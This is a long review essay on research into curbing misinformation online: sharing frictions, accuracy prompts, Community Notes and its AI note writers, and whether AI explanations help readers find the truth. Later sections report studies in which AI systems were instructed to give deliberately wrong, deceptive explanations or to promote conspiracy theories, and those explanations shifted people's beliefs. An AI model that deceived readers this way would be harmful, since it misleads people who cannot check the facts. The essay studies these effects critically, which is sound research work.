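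Jahn and colleagues propose teaching users with short quizzes on a platform's rules, which they would take when they try to share or like something. The researchers planned a field experiment to test this but had not yet run it in November 2025, when the University of Copenhagen announced that the work had appeared in *npj Complexity* (*Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation*, 2025). They hoped to run the experiment with a large platform and would otherwise use a simulated one.

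### Notices on selected posts

A platform can also add friction only to certain posts. During the pandemic, Facebook showed a notice when someone pressed "Share" on a link about COVID-19. The notice said that the post mentioned COVID-19, gave basic facts about the website behind the link and pointed to Facebook's own information page. The user could press "Continue" or "Go back".

In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) report a randomized test of this notice against ordinary sharing. They worked at Facebook, which had an interest in showing that its measures were effective. The notice also combined a delay with information, so the test can't separate their effects.

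People abandoned 45.8% of the shares on which the notice appeared. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases. In the other 41.3%, they clicked outside the notice, which closed it and cancelled the share. Some of them surely had second thoughts, but others may have believed they were just closing a pop-up and then pressed "Share" again. Someone who did that would count as one cancellation despite sharing the link, so the 45.8% may overstate how often people changed their minds.

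The effect also weakened with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. Among people who saw the notice at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, leveling off at around the fifth. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take the leveling off as a sign that the notice stays useful. But if many of the early cancellations were accidents, the rate could have fallen partly because people learned which button to press.

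A comparison of what the two groups saw afterward is better evidence, because only one group got the notice.

| Change caused by the notice | All views | Views of confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Views of misinformation fell about twelve times as much as views in general, so the mix that people saw became more truthful. The real benefit could be larger, because the test measured what people with the notice saw themselves and would have missed most of the effect on their friends, who could be in either group.

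However, the table doesn't show that users could tell true COVID links from false ones. The notice appeared only on COVID links, while "all views" covers links on every subject. Suppose the notice cut views of every COVID link by 20%, whether the link was true or false, and COVID links made up 2.2% of all views but 26% of views of misinformation. These figures are invented, but with them all views would fall by 0.44% and views of misinformation by 5.2%, almost exactly as Facebook found, even if users couldn't tell true links from false ones. To rule this out, Facebook would have had to report how views of true COVID links changed.

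Facebook's notice may therefore have worked because Facebook put it on a subject that attracted many falsehoods. A platform could get the same benefit on other such subjects. But the platform would be judging where falsehoods are common, rather than its users, and people would share fewer true posts on those subjects too.

TikTok was even more selective, putting a banner only on videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but couldn't confirm. Anyone who tried to share one saw a reminder and had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". Gina Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok, reported that this reduced shares of the flagged videos by 24% and likes by 7%. Irrational Labs, which designed the warning with TikTok, describes the test in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*. The company says that the 24% comes from a comparison with a control group and that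 it has disclosed as much as it legally can.

The extra step applied only to sharing, so the fall in likes must have had another cause, most likely the banner, which probably also caused some of the fall in shares. TikTok said that it removed videos once fact-checkers had established that they were false, so the warning went on doubtful videos that hadn't been shown to be false, and some of them may have been true. Reducing shares of these videos by 24% is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how accurately viewers judged them.

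*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (2021) found that Trump's posts with a warning label spread further than those without one, while blocking people from engaging with a post limited its spread. But Twitter chose which posts to label, and it may well have chosen ones that were going to spread anyway, so the comparison can't show that labels backfire.

### Reminders about accuracy

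Unlike these measures, accuracy prompts don't put an obstacle in front of a particular post. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in a randomized experiment on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. Some participants had to make an extra click to confirm that they wanted to share. Others got a message about misinformation, a request to consider the content carefully, or a fact-check. The message about misinformation worked best, reducing sharing of false news and increasing sharing of true news. An obstacle alone would be unlikely to increase sharing of true news.

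Guriev and colleagues also built a statistical model of why people shared less false news. They attribute the effects mostly to friction and to people thinking about their reputations, and very little to people changing their minds about what was true. This fits the survey experiments, where prompts seemed to get people to use what they already knew.

*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook et al., 2021) included the first large test of whether an accuracy prompt changes what people actually share. Pennycook and colleagues used automated Twitter accounts to send private messages to 5,379 users, asking each whether a single nonpolitical headline was accurate. The users had previously shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, right-leaning sites that fact-checkers consider untrustworthy (Nieman Lab, 2021). After the message, they shared news from better sources.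 1Cademy's study notes on the paper (2021) put the improvement in source quality at 4.8%.

An unexpected private message is hard to ignore, and a platform would be unlikely to send millions of them. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes trials that delivered the same idea through ordinary advertisements. Meta researchers ran one trial on Facebook, which Meta owns, and a team of academics ran the others on Twitter.

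The Facebook trial covered 33 million American users for three weeks in early 2023. Half of them saw messages about accuracy, about three each in total, in place of some of their usual ads. Some messages gave tips on thinking critically, one was a nine-second video with the instruction to "check for accuracy", and others asked users how important accuracy was to them or included the statistic that 88% of Americans care about it.

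In the hour after the first message, people who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any. This is a relative fall from a chance that was already small. The other 93.5% of the sample, who hadn't shared misinformation that week, showed no effect, which is unsurprising because they had very little to cut back on.

Among the earlier sharers, misinformation posts fell by about 2.9%, while other posts fell by 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two was significant, so people shared slightly more accurate content rather than just posting less. The discernment ratio improved by about 2.3%, compared with 11% for accuracy prompts in surveys. But over the full three weeks, Lin and Pennycook found no significant effect on whether people shared misinformation, either among earlier sharers or among all users.

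Lin and Pennycook think the reminders wear off quickly and that people need more of them. They tested this on Twitter by showing people about three messages a day for between 8 and 22 days, using 50 different videos so that users wouldn't tune them out. The three experiments included 75,763 active users who had recently posted dubious material. Users assigned to see the messages shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the others. Only about 60% of those assigned saw a message, and Lin and Pennycook estimate that the reduction among those who did was 6.3%.

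The effect did not appear to fade during these campaigns. Using 50 different videos may have helped, since Facebook's COVID notice lost much of its effect by the fifth viewing, but nobody compared the 50 videos with a single video shown repeatedly.

The Twitter results have some limitations. The researchers mostly counted links to low-quality websites, which can publish true stories. In the experiment on Canadian users, they counted hashtags connected with a protest against vaccine rules, and a hashtag shows what side someone is on more than whether they are telling the truth. Counting links instead gave similar results. Sharing of low-quality content fell significantly more than sharing of other content, which barely changed, but the fraction of people's tweets that were low-quality did not change significantly. The evidence that the mix of content improved is therefore weaker than the evidence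 that people shared less low-quality content.

A fourth experiment, on 81,290 people who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently, found no significant effect. When Lin and Pennycook pooled all four experiments, the overall reduction was 0.8% and no longer significant. They argue that the fourth group shouldn't count against the method, because a reminder can only stop people who were about to share something false. The Facebook results support this argument, but it means that the 3.7% applies to a small group of active users, whom a platform would have to find first.

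Small effects could still add up. If each person in a chain of three improved by the 2.3% seen on Facebook, the ratio of false to true posts at the end would be about 7% lower. But most people in a real chain wouldn't have recently shared misinformation, and the trials found no effect for them.

### A null result, and the choice of time window

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran an even larger campaign on Twitter and found no benefit. They used a 30-second video that taught people to recognize emotional manipulation. From a list of 967,640 users, they aimed this video at half and a video about how children learn at the rest. They expected the first group to post less angry and fearful material and fewer links to unreliable sites.

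In the pilot, which covered 200,000 of the users, unreliable sites accounted for 0.47% of tweets with links in both groups. The main study found no meaningful improvement in what people posted or retweeted either.

This is very weak evidence about whether the video works, because few people on the list saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the people on the list and filled the rest of the audience with other users. About a quarter of the people it targeted were counted as having seen the video, so at most 7.5% of the list could have watched it, and the researchers couldn't tell which people those were. If the video had reduced bad sharing by 6.3% among those who saw it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by about 0.5%, which would be easy to miss. The researchers say this isn't a true null result.

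The choice of users made an effect even less likely. They followed accounts that had posted misinformation, according to Birdwatch (the forerunner of Twitter's Community Notes), but many may never have shared any themselves.

The researchers compared how the two groups changed around the start of the campaign, using windows that ranged from one hour on either side to the whole period of the data. Over the whole period, most emotions differed significantly between the groups, even though earlier research suggests that the video's effect fades within two days. With a window of a day or half a day on either side, retweets expressing some emotions increased and others decreased, in no sensible pattern. Narrower windows changed which effects were significant and their direction, and with one hour on either side the effects almost vanished. A different statistical method then produced small but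 significant increases in angry and sad retweets, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

A dishonest or merely hopeful researcher could have picked one of these windows and reported a success. Roozenbeek and colleagues direct this warning partly at Lin and Pennycook, whose Facebook result appears in the first hour but not over three weeks. A short window is reasonable if reminders fade within the hour, but the choice would be more convincing if the researchers had good reason beforehand to expect that. The objection applies less to the Twitter trials, which measured sharing throughout each campaign.

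Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why any method of this kind is likely to have small effects. It can only affect users who are about to share something false by mistake, have paid attention to the message and still remember it. Each condition excludes many people. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which most people who shared misinformation had partisan motives.

People who took a quiz about spotting internet trolls retweeted less of everything for a full week. The quiz may have made them warier in general, which is the same result Twitter got from its comment box.

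### Which trials deserve the most weight

The ranking below gives the most weight to random assignment, whether people actually received the treatment, and whether the researchers reported results for true and false content separately.

| Trial | Strength of design | Did sharing become more truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy advertisements on Facebook and Twitter | Randomized and very large, with separate results for misinformation and other posts | Slightly, among recent sharers of misinformation |
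| 2. Private accuracy messages on Twitter | Field experiment on real sharing, but small and hard for a platform to copy | Yes, judged by the quality of sources |
| 3. Facebook's COVID notice | Randomized, but run by Facebook staff and without separate figures for true COVID links | The mix improved, perhaps only because of where Facebook put the notice |
| 4. Twitter's comment prompt, studied by Ershov and Morales | Not randomized, but independent and carefully checked | No, judged by the quality of outlets |
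| 5. TikTok's warning | Had a control group, but TikTok published few details | Unknown, because the videos were unverified |
| 6. Twitter's comment prompt, by Twitter's own figures | Compared sharing before and after, during an election | Unknown, because Twitter reported only volume |
| 7. The video about emotional manipulation | Large and controlled, but at most 7.5% of users saw the video | Can't tell |

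The order of the middle rows is debatable. TikTok used a control group, which might make its test better than anything Ershov and Morales could do from outside Twitter, but so little about the test is public that it is hard to give it much credit.

The large percentages in these trials mostly measure the drop in sharing, and the figures for truthfulness are much smaller. The best evidence of a selective effect comes from reminders, which add no friction and ask for no reasons. None of the trials randomly assigned users to explain how they knew that a post was true, so Fazio's result has yet to be properly tested on a platform. Twitter's experience suggests that such a test would first have to deal with people who type only one word.

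## The view that AI explanations help readers reach the truth

Some people who think NASA faked the Moon landings point to photographs in which the American flag seems to wave. If an AI assistant replies only that the landings were real, they can take its word or not, and people who suspect a cover-up probably won't. If the assistant also explains that a horizontal rod held out the flag's top edge, they could look for the rod in the photographs, object that it doesn't account for everything, and remember the explanation the next time they see the flag.

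People who favor AI explanations think they help readers reach the truth on most questions, because readers can weigh, contest and remember a reason but can only trust or distrust a bare verdict. Legal rights to an explanation rest on the same idea, since it is hard to appeal against a decision without knowing the grounds for it. If this view is right, good reasons should persuade even people who distrust the source, and the change of mind should last.

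### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence for this view is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had little success with people who already believed them. Costello and his coauthors suspected that the counterarguments had been too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, and committed believers often know more about the subject than those who argue with them. A language model has information about nearly every theory and can respond to the particular evidence each person brings up.

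Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each account into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For about 60% of them, the model had their stated evidence and instructions to argue against the theory. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and rated the statement again at the end.

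In the first of two experiments, confidence in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the model than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both are falls of about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had argued with the model ended with confidence below 50, compared with 2% of the others. Confidence also fell among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, but only by about 6 points.

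Costello and colleagues followed up with participants in the first experiment after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't reply had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still be 12.7 points. Such a lasting effect is impressive for a conversation of less than ten minutes. It supports the claim that people remember reasons, although the researchers measured whether people kept their new beliefs, not whether they could recall the arguments.

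A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model had instructions to argue against whatever theory a participant named, and about 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were so few of them that the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

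In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the paper, attached a warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the fall in belief is still about 20%, though some detailed figures may have changed slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments. These replications are reassuring because the original team took part in many of the later experiments.

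### Whether the facts do the work

A patient, polite AI that writes hundreds of words might change minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence. People may defer to it because it seems neutral, or may enjoy having their theory taken seriously. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 participants talked to GPT-4.

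| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2024 version | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

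Only the last version did detectably worse than the original. It was also the closest the experiment came to a verdict without reasons. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but then offered stories, analogies and sympathy for the people affected by the events. These conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the others.

This is good evidence that facts and reasoning account for most of the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so a friendly tone or an air of neutrality could still contribute. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and logical argument, so it isn't clear whether people most need facts, sources or argument.

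A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether people need a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's own evidence, and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the effect. Such a message is much closer than a debate to what people usually get from an AI assistant, which is an answer with some reasons. The result also suggests that reasons can persuade people who have no chance to contest them. Arguing back may help in other ways, such as catching the AI's mistakes, but this experiment couldn't measure that because the AI made almost none.

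In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report the most direct comparison between reasons and a bare verdict. Their two experiments covered 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. People were less confident in these claims after a conversation in which an AI checked them than after an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The conversations were more personal than the statement and required more effort from people, so reasons weren't the only difference. Still, two quite different designs now suggest that reasons have an effect beyond that of a verdict alone.

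### People who distrust the AI

Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants to test whether people were only deferring to a machine. If they were, those who distrust AI should hardly have changed their minds. People with fairly low trust in AI still shifted by about 11 points. Those with more trust shifted further, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale.

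Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work on people who think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. Reasons can evidently persuade people without coming from a trusted source, though they persuade less when the source is openly distrusted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, it persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. That makes sense, because most readers can't check most facts for themselves, and someone who suspects the AI of taking sides may also suspect it of choosing facts that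 favor its side.

The method has worked on other subjects too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied it to very old prejudices in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about very recent events, when an AI had little evidence to cite yet. In one of its experiments, 789 American adults took part within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and the conversations still reduced belief.

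Another experiment in the same paper concerned the shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. People whom the AI had argued out of conspiracy theories about Kirk were no less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting, though there was weak evidence that they believed other popular theories slightly less. In the 2024 experiments, too, belief in theories that the AI hadn't discussed fell by only about 3 points. People seem mostly to learn the facts of the case being discussed, which makes their beliefs more accurate without making them much better at judging other claims.

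All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

### Corrections with reasons on X

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), shows people written reasons they haven't asked for. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree with one another rate it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

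Researchers can't randomly assign notes to posts, so they have to estimate how posts with notes would have spread without them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, built a comparison for each post from other posts that had been spreading similarly. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, compared the change in reposting when a note appeared with the change over the same period for posts without a visible note.

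According to Miller and colleagues' summary of the two studies, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared in the first, and notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average in the second. A note also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced the growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Twitter's comment prompt had shown the opposite pattern, with right-wing outlets losing fewer retweets.

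These falls are much larger than the few percent that accuracy reminders achieved on Facebook and Twitter, but the comparison favors the notes because volunteers have already picked out the posts that get them, while a reminder has to help people notice false posts by themselves. A note also can't undo reposts made before it appeared, and Slaughter and colleagues suspect that a late note may even draw attention to a stale post.

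These studies also don't show that the reasons caused the fall. A note tells readers that other people consider a post misleading, and a warning flag without reasons would do that too. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs compared notes with generic flags in 2024. According to Miller and colleagues, people in that study trusted fact-checks more when the text dealt with the particular post. This supports giving reasons, since people may ignore a warning they don't trust. But more trust doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since a specific but wrong note might gain trust in the same way.

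*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that a note teaches anything to the person it corrects. Other users reposted the corrected users' new posts less in the first week, but there was no significant change over four weeks. Perhaps people who post misleading things in public have more at stake than survey participants, or perhaps a couple of sentences under a post are too little to change their habits.

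### Notes written by AI

Volunteers can write only so many notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that language models should write notes alongside people, while only people rate the notes. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. By September 2026, it was showing 86% more notes a day than before.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It searched for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts. More than 42,000 volunteers rated the notes, and the AI notes were labeled as AI-written.

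X showed 13% of the AI's notes to everyone, compared with 18% of those by people. But X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, the AI's notes scored higher, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among centrist and left-leaning raters and by about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI's notes also scored slightly higher among volunteers who had rated every note on a post.

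Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources (58%, compared with 51% for people's notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But among raters who found fault with a note, about the same proportion marked it as incorrect, 24% for the AI and 23% for people. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie more in tone and sourcing than in accuracy. Raters also complained more often that the AI's notes weren't needed, often because it had corrected a joke.

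By June 2026, the AI writer that Miller's team operates was producing 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people, so each group covers posts that the other misses.

### Reasons that have already passed a test

In nearly all the conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI argued for the truth, because the researchers recruited people who believed theories that were almost all false and told the AI to argue against them. This is a good test of whether accurate reasons can change people's minds, but it can't show whether people would reject inaccurate ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to promote conspiracy theories increased belief in them.

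These experiments measure how often people follow the AI when it is right. They include almost no cases in which it is wrong, so they can't measure overreliance or error recovery. As in the invented example at the start, readers could follow more right answers and still have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary users of AI assistants often don't know whether an answer is right, and nobody has told the assistant beforehand which side is true.

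Community Notes has a different safeguard. It shows readers only a small selection of what its writers produce. Miller and colleagues report that in four weeks, leaving out retries and revisions, their AI writer drafted notes in about 195,500 cases. Automatic filters discarded most of these drafts, and the writer submitted notes in about 37,600 cases. X showed notes to everyone in about 3,500 cases, fewer than 2% of those with drafts.

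Many of the others were probably accurate. Some were about posts that didn't need a note, and others never got the roughly ten ratings a note effectively needs before X will show it. But an AI assistant that explains every answer is more like a system that publishes all 195,500 drafts, so the success of the 3,500 can't show how readers would fare with the rest.

The filter also selects for raters' approval, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Miller's team trained one of its models on what people had found helpful, and another to predict whether a note would win approval. This should produce more accurate notes if raters check sources carefully, but if they mostly respond to a neutral tone and respectable links, it will produce notes with those qualities whether or not they are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite one encouraging check, in which outside researchers judged 97% of a set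 of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but that study was published in 2024, before X allowed AI writers.

### Explaining how a warning system works

The explanations so far have been justifications. A platform might instead offer a process explanation, which describes how its warning system reaches its verdicts. This would be much cheaper because the same text could go on every warning. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested process explanations on 1,473 Americans in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness...*.

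Participants rated how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no warnings. A second group saw every false headline with a label that attributed the verdict to a system combining AI with ratings from ordinary people. A third group saw the same labels with a short explanation of how the system worked.

Without labels, people rated true headlines 0.27 points higher than false ones. The gap rose to 0.40 with plain labels and to 0.48 with explained ones. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation roughly doubled the label's effect, though by these figures the effect was about 1.6 times as large. The difference between the two kinds of label was not statistically significant, and by their analysis there was an 11% chance that the explanation hadn't helped.

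The design may have hidden part of the benefit. People in the plain-label group had also read a statement about the system before they started, so the experiment tested the value of repeating the explanation beside each label. Many participants also weren't paying close attention. In the plain-label group, more people remembered seeing labels with an explanation than labels without one.

Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the explanation made people trust the labels more. If it did help, it must have worked another way, perhaps by making the labels more noticeable or informative.

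The imaginary system labeled every false headline and no true ones, so anyone who paid more attention to the labels became more discerning, even if they learned nothing from the explanation about when to believe the system. If the system had sometimes labeled true stories as false, the same explanation could have made people's sharing less accurate.

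## The view that AI explanations persuade readers whether or not they are right

Skeptics about AI explanations suspect that people who accept an AI's good reasons would have accepted bad ones just as readily. They claim that an explanation makes readers more likely to agree with an answer, by about as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right. On this view, readers grow more confident without getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

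This view can be true even if readers reject many wrong answers, as long as adding an explanation doesn't help them reject more. A good test of it separates right answers from wrong ones and compares explained answers with the same answers without explanations. Few experiments do both.

### Predicting grades and incomes

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make predictions with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half predicted whether secondary school students had passed a course, using facts such as study time and the parents' education. The other half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income, using facts such as age, education and marital status. GPT-4o was right about roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the adults.

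Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw a written explanation, which the model was prompted to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it. After a short practice, everyone made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

The researchers preregistered the predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, make their decisions less accurate, and make their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. But neither accuracy nor the link between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations than when they saw only its prediction, but the increase was significant only for neutral explanations. Persuasive explanations came close to significance,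 while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

Marusich and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right, to find out why people followed it more often without becoming more accurate. People who saw predictions without explanations followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, and in some cases more. This is the pattern the skeptics describe, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered results.

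The lack of a difference in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose explanations raised agreement by 5 percentage points for right and wrong predictions alike, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss.

Two other unplanned analyses are consistent with this finding. About 30% of the people who saw bare predictions or neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either of the two persuasive kinds of explanation, though this difference was not statistically significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

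These tasks favor the skeptics' view because participants couldn't look up whether a student had passed and could use an explanation only to decide which facts to weigh. Factual claims should be a fairer test, since readers may know something about the subject or notice a mistake.

### Fact-checks that are convincingly wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other. For each claim, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a short paragraph saying whether the claim was true and why. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

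The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly. The last row comes from a group that saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it, and no overall verdict.

| What people saw with the claim | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
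| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

On average, people who saw the explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for those who saw nothing. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw the explanation did worse than chance. They also spent about as long on its wrong answers as on its right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't arouse much suspicion. Many said that they knew nothing about the subject and that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages.

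Some people did catch the mistakes, most often because an explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. People who saw only the explanation and correctly overruled it cited this kind of contradiction as their reason about 41% of the time. A bare "false" would not have given them this clue, so explanations can sometimes help readers as their supporters hope. This benefit would shrink with a model that contradicted itself less often, because its explanations would contain fewer such clues.

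Showing people arguments for both sides, instead of ChatGPT's single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong. But it lowered their accuracy where the single explanation was right, and because that explanation was usually right, their average accuracy fell. One false claim was that Joe Torre had the third-most wins of any baseball manager. ChatGPT's argument for the claim ranked him third, and its argument against ranked him fifth, which was correct. A reader with no other source could only guess which ranking was false.

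Each group had only 16 people, so the 35% figure is based on about 70 judgments. A bigger problem is that no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation. People might have followed a verdict of "false" just as often without one, in which case the explanation itself did no harm.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of AI verdicts with and without explanations. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw an explanation. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. For example, one false headline said Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza",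 and the wrong explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the increase from adding an explanation is the clearest evidence from the fact-checking experiments that explanations themselves can mislead.

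Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than right ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel and emotional. The rating scale could also explain the difference, because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after a correct explanation but down by three after a wrong one. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this comparison, so it isn't good evidence that falsehoods are more persuasive than the truth.

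The quality of the reasoning made some difference. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be correct whenever the explanation is true. Wrong explanations that were logically invalid raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did. Readers apparently noticed, at least some of the time, whether the reasons supported the verdict. But scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave readers no detectable protection.

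*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers about 600 people who judged trivia. It unintentionally illustrates the problem. Flight recorders are bright orange, but the researchers treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

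### When the AI can't say

Real AI fact-checks often fail by not reaching a verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true, and asked either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave uncertain answers on the other two. But it confirmed only three of the true headlines, called four false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13.

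In the preregistered analysis, the AI fact-checks did not improve discernment, the gap between the proportions of true and false headlines that people believed. The gap shrank by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Fact-checks by people widened it by 18 points.

DeVerna and colleagues then ran an analysis they hadn't planned, separating the headlines ChatGPT had got right, got wrong or been unsure about. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. But people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that it confirmed.

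These results rest on very few headlines and only partly fit the skeptics' view. People followed ChatGPT when it wrongly rejected true headlines, but its 18 correct rejections of false headlines had no significant effect on belief, perhaps because participants already doubted those stories. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines, so it had little chance to do the same, which probably explains much of the difference.

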